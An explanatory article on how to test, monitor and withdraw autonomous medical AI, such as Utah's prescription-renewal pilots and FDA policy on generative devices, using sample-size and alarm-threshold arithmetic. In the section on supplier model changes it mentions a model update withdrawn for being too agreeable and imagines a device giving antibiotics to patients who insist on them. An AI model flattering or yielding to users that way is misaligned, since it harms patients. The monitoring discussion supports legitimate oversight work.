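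Under their original terms in Utah, Doctronic and Legion each have physicians review 1,250 cases before moving to random checks. If none of the 1,250 contained a serious error, the true rate could still be 0.24%, or about one in 420. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error, and a single serious error among them raises the requirement to about 47,000.

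These figures assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate of 2.4%.

Utah's newer requirement of 250 prescriptions for each group of medications has a similar limitation. A clean record across nine groups would put the average error rate below about 0.13%, but the rate for blood thinners alone could still be as high as 1.2%.

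Testers can show much more with the same number of cases if they choose them deliberately. Suppose one renewal request in 100 contains a hidden danger, such as a new kidney problem. A random sample of 250 would include only two or three of these. If testers instead give the AI 250 requests that all contain such a danger, and it refuses or refers every one, they can conclude that it misses fewer than 1.2% of them. Missed dangers would then make up less than 1.2% of 1% of all requests, or about one in 8,300. Testers would need 25,000 random cases without a miss to show the same thing. However, they can deliberately include only the dangers they have thought of.

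### Passing by luck

An agreement test has a similar problem, because a system slightly below the required standard will sometimes pass. Legion's AI, for example, can pass its first stage with up to four disagreements in 250 requests. A system whose true agreement rate is 97% would average seven or eight disagreements, but it would still pass about one time in eight.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing "above 98% on 250" | Chance of passing "above 99% on 1,000" |
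|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | Almost none |
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

Legion's second stage, with 1,000 requests, separates good systems from mediocre ones far better than the first. But physicians review those requests only after the AI has acted, so patients bear the risk while the better evidence is being collected. A regulator could avoid this by running the larger test while physicians still approve every renewal, but they would have to do four times as much reviewing before the AI could act without their approval.

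The rules also need to cover what happens after a failure. If a company could retest with another 250 requests after each failure, a system with 97% agreement would have about an even chance of passing within five attempts.

### How quickly a weekly sample detects a problem

Even passing a fair test shows only how that version of the AI performed on the patients in the test. To find out whether performance has changed since, an operator can have clinicians review a random sample of recent decisions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a week and 1% are wrong. Clinicians check 100 of them each week, about the share that Utah's agreements require in their last stage, and five or more errors trigger an alarm. If the error rate stays at 1%, false alarms occur less than once in five years.

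If the error rate rises to 3%, the average sample contains three errors, and only 18% of samples contain the five or more that trigger the alarm. The alarm therefore takes about five and a half weeks on average to go off, and by then the AI has made about 110 more errors than it would have at the old rate. About one time in seven, the alarm takes more than ten weeks.

A larger sample shortens the delay. In this table, each alarm level keeps false alarms to roughly one every four to six years.

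| Decisions checked each week | Errors that set off the alarm | Average time to the alarm | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.5 weeks | 110 |
| 200 | 7 | 2.5 weeks | 51 |
| 500 | 12 | 1.2 weeks | 24 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.0 weeks | 20 |

Going from 100 checks a week to 200 prevents about 59 of the extra errors, and going from 500 to 1,000 prevents about four. Most of the benefit comes from the first increases, so an operator who can run 200 checks a week has little reason to run 1,000 unless each error is very harmful.

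Operators can also learn more from the same 100 weekly checks by combining evidence across weeks. For example, they could keep a running score, adding the number of errors found each week and subtracting two. The score never falls below zero, and they raise the alarm when it reaches four. This method, a simple form of cumulative sum chart, would detect the rise to 3% in about 4.4 weeks on average, with a false alarm about once in 11 years. It works because four errors in each of two consecutive weeks are strong evidence of a problem, although neither week would set off the original alarm.

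Careless reviewing weakens monitoring far more than a small sample does. If the clinicians notice only half the errors, the original alarm takes about 56 weeks on average instead of five and a half. An operator who knew this could cut the delay to about 16 weeks by lowering the alarm threshold to four errors. Operators can check how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors in the sample, much as a hospital could test the people who sign off its AI's decisions.

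Random samples are poor at catching very rare errors. If fatal mistakes rose from one in 10,000 decisions to one in 1,000, clinicians checking 100 decisions a week would find the first one after about ten weeks, when the AI had probably made about ten. To catch such errors, an operator should check every decision of the riskiest kind, such as each renewal of a blood thinner.

### Watching every decision

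According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper on generative devices suggests three kinds of monitoring: clinicians' reviews of samples, repeated benchmark tests, and statistics that reveal drift. It also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of the monitoring.

Repeating the benchmark is the quickest way to detect a change in the software. If the AI used to get 10 of 1,000 test cases wrong and now gets 30 wrong, the operator knows the same night. But the test cases stay the same when the patients change, so the benchmark can't measure how well the AI performs at a clinic that has started to see older and sicker people.

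Drift statistics can reveal such changes, because they compare current cases and outputs with earlier ones. They don't require anyone to establish the right answers, so software can calculate them from every decision. In the first months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests. With 1,000 requests a week, that figure would vary by chance between about 69% and 75% in most weeks, so a jump to 80% would be obvious immediately. But the cause might be healthier customers rather than a worse AI. A real problem can also go unnoticed. If the error rate rose from 1% to 3% and all the extra errors were wrong approvals, the approval rate would only rise to 74%.

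Drift statistics work best when the change is large. De Vries and colleagues (2023) found a large change when they ran a commercial mammography AI on past examinations from a British screening programme. The share of women whom the AI would have called back for further tests roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, although the AI itself had not changed. A hospital using the AI would have needed to set a new threshold for each version of the machines' software.

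Slower changes are harder to see. Davis and colleagues (2017) developed models to predict kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals and followed their performance for nine years. The models still ranked patients well, so the area under the curve stayed fairly stable, but they increasingly overestimated everyone's risk. An AI that acted whenever the predicted risk passed a fixed level would have acted on more and more patients who didn't need it. Operators therefore have to check both the ranking and how the predicted number of cases compares with the actual number.

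An AI supervisor can examine every decision and pass the suspicious ones to a clinician. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones. In a normal week, with ten errors in 1,000 decisions, it would flag about 28 decisions, including eight of the errors. A clinician who read those 28 would find eight times as many errors, on average, as one who read 100 chosen at random. However, the supervisor may miss the same kinds of errors that the AI tends to make, so clinicians still need to read a random sample to estimate how much it misses.

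Reports of injuries come too late and too rarely to replace any of this. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the FDA's reporting system has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for problems specific to AI. The association suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. These fields would help only if the hospital had already noticed the drift.

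### Less proof before release, more monitoring afterwards

On page 19 of its paper, the FDA says it is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about generative devices and rely more on postmarket monitoring. Innolitics calls this potentially the most important idea in the document. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a device in one group of patients, months before launch, and that the company must pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring continues while the product is on sale and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics builds monitoring systems for device makers, so it has a commercial interest in the change, but its argument about cost is fair.

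For errors as rare as one in 10,000, real use may also be the only practical source of proof. Hardly any company could afford a premarket trial with 30,000 cases, while a service that makes 1,000 decisions a week reaches that number in 30 weeks. But somebody has to check all 30,000 decisions. At 100 a week, that would take nearly six years, and the maker would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

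The trade also makes more sense for some errors than for others. Monitoring starts to protect people only after the AI has harmed or endangered some of them, so it suits mistakes that show up quickly and that clinicians can correct, such as a needless referral for an eye exam. It works much less well when the AI wrongly clears a patient with early eye disease, because the monitoring data could look excellent for years before anyone noticed the error.

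According to Lenz, the FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows this kind of trade. The agency can authorise some devices while questions about their effectiveness remain, if later data can answer them, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so. Lenz also identifies a gap in the current quality rules, which require makers to retest a released product when they change its design, because a generative device can get worse without any such change.

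Other supporters attach conditions. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the telehealth lobbying group ATA Action wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products and favours joint federal and state pilots. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. This request deserves an answer because shadow deployment can provide thousands of real cases before the AI's mistakes can hurt anyone, which removes part of the need for the trade.

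Hospitals worry that they will have to do the monitoring. In a letter, the American Hospital Association says that vendors must be responsible for the continuing performance of what they sell, partly because hospitals often can't see how a product reaches its conclusions. It adds that some rural hospitals and others serving poorer areas may not have the staff to monitor AI. In the same letter, though, it proposes that makers who submit detailed monitoring plans should be able to get several uses of a product cleared with fewer applications.

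When the FDA asked more broadly about monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should do the monitoring, and device companies wanted the agency to rely on existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that AdvaMed was among the groups that favored existing rules. A company can reasonably prefer existing rules both before and after a device reaches the market, but it can't reasonably expect lighter premarket review in return for monitoring it already has to do.

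CTA, a trade association for technology companies, told the FDA that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative AI after deployment, or how. Unless their contract specifies who does the monitoring, a hospital and the manufacturer could each assume that the other is reading the weekly sample.

### The radiology petition

The FDA had rejected one version of the trade four months before publishing its paper. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, petitioned the agency to exempt some programs from premarket review. These programs help radiologists find or diagnose abnormalities, or move urgent scans up the queue.

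The petition would have let a company with one cleared product release similar ones without a new 510(k), as long as it followed a postmarket plan and met conditions on transparency and training. A clearance for a triage program would have counted only towards other triage programs. Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the company that filed the petition did so because, in its view, American rules lead manufacturers to offer far fewer functions in the United States than in Europe.

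Members consulted by the American College of Radiology (2026) doubted that one clearance showed a company could build a good product for another part of the body or another kind of scan. They also feared that a sudden increase in exempt products could exceed the FDA's capacity to find and correct problems. The exemption would have shifted work to radiology practices, which receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large hospitals might manage this work, but small practices would mostly have to trust the manufacturer.

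Another objection was that exempt products would not have the summaries that the FDA publishes after each 510(k) clearance, which are the main public source on how these devices perform. If the FDA did grant the petition, the College wanted manufacturers to publish equivalent summaries and their monitoring results. It also wanted them to sell only to sites that contribute data to an independent national registry, which would compare each site's results with those elsewhere. The College runs such a registry and would benefit, but a registry is useful because a single hospital may see too few errors to notice a change that would be clear across 50 hospitals.

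The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey describes its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. For one type of product, every application the agency cleared over several years had first been put on hold, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of these applications came from companies that already had an authorisation. This is good evidence that experienced companies still submit inadequate tests, although a poorly documented test doesn't prove that the device is unsafe.

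The FDA also objected that manufacturers would have judged their own devices' risks and designed monitoring to match, while the agency would have had no way to assess the plans. It rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if a device got worse. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist often can't tell a true alarm from a false one until the patient has had a biopsy.

Most of the public comments opposed the petition. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai counted 48 comments and emphasised what it saw as broad agreement that the gap between the United States and other countries is real and harms patients.

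Every product in the petition was assistive, so a radiologist also read the scan. If the FDA doesn't trust monitoring to replace premarket review for these products, it has less reason to trust it for an autonomous AI, whose errors no radiologist would see. The August paper is compatible with the denial only if the agency keeps the power to approve each monitoring plan and to act on the results.

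### Changes approved in advance

In its denial, the FDA directed manufacturers to a more limited option, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then release any change that follows it without applying again. A founder of Innolitics has compared this to writing software against a set of tests that the regulator has already approved.

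For example, the maker of a retinal AI might plan to add new cameras, testing each on at least 150 people with the disease and requiring the lower confidence bound for sensitivity to exceed 80%. If a camera passes, clinics can use it within weeks; otherwise, they keep the old version.

These plans work well for changes that a company can foresee. They can't cover a new purpose, such as detecting glaucoma, and they don't help with drift, because it isn't planned. Small changes could also add up to a large one. If each new version is allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 87% to 82%. The plan should therefore require the company to compare every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

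### When a supplier changes the model

Many generative devices depend on a model that another company runs and updates. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because it had made the model too agreeable, a fault that the company's tests had not stopped. If the model behind a medical device changed in this way, the device might become more willing to give antibiotics to patients who insisted on them, even though its maker had changed nothing.

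The FDA has asked how makers could detect and respond to such updates and, according to Covington, mentions both contracts and technical controls. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of changes or to keep a particular version available (known as pinning). Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate both now. Pinning only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old models. The maker has to test a replacement before then or take the device out of use.

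The technical control is to test every night whether the model's behaviour has changed. Innolitics proposed this to the FDA in 2024 to detect when a supplier had changed a model without telling anyone. The test needs few resources and would probably catch a broad change in behaviour. It could miss a change that affects only patients with an unusual combination of illnesses, unless the test set includes some of them.

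It is less clear who is responsible when a device's maker doesn't control the underlying model. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has invited comment on how its expectations should apply in that case. A sensible default would be for the device to stop acting without human sign-off whenever its maker can't confirm which version of the model is running. This would give the maker a strong reason to insist on a good contract with the model's supplier.

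### Who can stop a system

The hospital or clinic using an AI can usually stop it fastest. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off Epic's sepsis alert because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the software was raising too many false alarms. Wong and colleagues (2021) later found that the share of patients who set off the alert had more than doubled across 24 American hospitals. Michigan already had a committee overseeing clinical AI, which could make the decision quickly. The alert only assisted doctors, who could keep looking for sepsis without it.

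Regulators act more slowly and usually need stronger grounds. The FDA can order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, but makers start nearly all recalls themselves. In Europe, a notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate behind a CE mark. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require hospitals to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers people, and to inform the supplier and the authorities. Utah can end an agreement at any time, and some of its newer agreements automatically return an AI to full physician review after a serious event.

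When a device is recalled, the maker usually corrects the software or warns users, and the product stays on sale. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls, affecting 60 of them. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults were present from the start and that better premarket testing might have found them.

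Some of the other 890 devices may also have had faults, because a recall requires somebody to notice a problem and trace it to the device. A gradual fall in sensitivity is easy to miss, so the study is better evidence about sudden, visible failures than about drift.

### A written rule for returning to full review

Stopping an autonomous system is harder than turning off an alert, because people have to take over its decisions. Clinics should decide how to do this in advance, while nobody is under pressure to keep the service running. A rule for a prescription renewal service might look like this.

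| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Authority | The physician on duty can stop the AI at any hour without the company's consent |
| Single events | One serious injury, or one renewal of a drug on the excluded list |
| Error counts | A running score of four in the weekly sample |
| Changes | A new model version or source of patient records, until the AI passes its benchmark again |
| Missing data | Two weeks without a completed sample |
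| Recent decisions | Physicians recheck renewals issued since the problem probably began, riskiest drugs first |
| Staffing | Named physicians can take over every request within a day |
| Return | The corrected AI passes a new test under full review, including cases like those it got wrong |

Without the entry on missing data, a company with worsening results would do better to stop reporting than to report honestly.

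Rechecking recent decisions can be a large job. In the earlier example, the AI would have made about 5,500 decisions, including some 165 errors, in the five and a half weeks before the alarm. The physicians could save time by starting with the decisions most like the errors in the sample. A screening programme would have to reread the mammograms the AI had cleared and perhaps invite some women back.

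Staffing may be the hardest part of a withdrawal plan to carry out. In the Córdoba breast-screening trial, the AI strategy reduced radiologists' reading by 63.6%, so a programme that relied on it would suddenly need about 2.7 times as much reading if the AI were withdrawn. If the extra radiologists had left or lost practice, managers would be tempted to ignore a monitoring alarm. A programme could prepare by keeping an agreement with another hospital, or by deciding in advance which women could safely wait.

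The AI's earlier record should count for little once its maker has corrected it, because that record belongs to the old version. After a new run of 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could again be as high as 1 in 83. The maker should also have to present results from a few hundred cases of the kind that caused the suspension, since a random 250 might not contain any.
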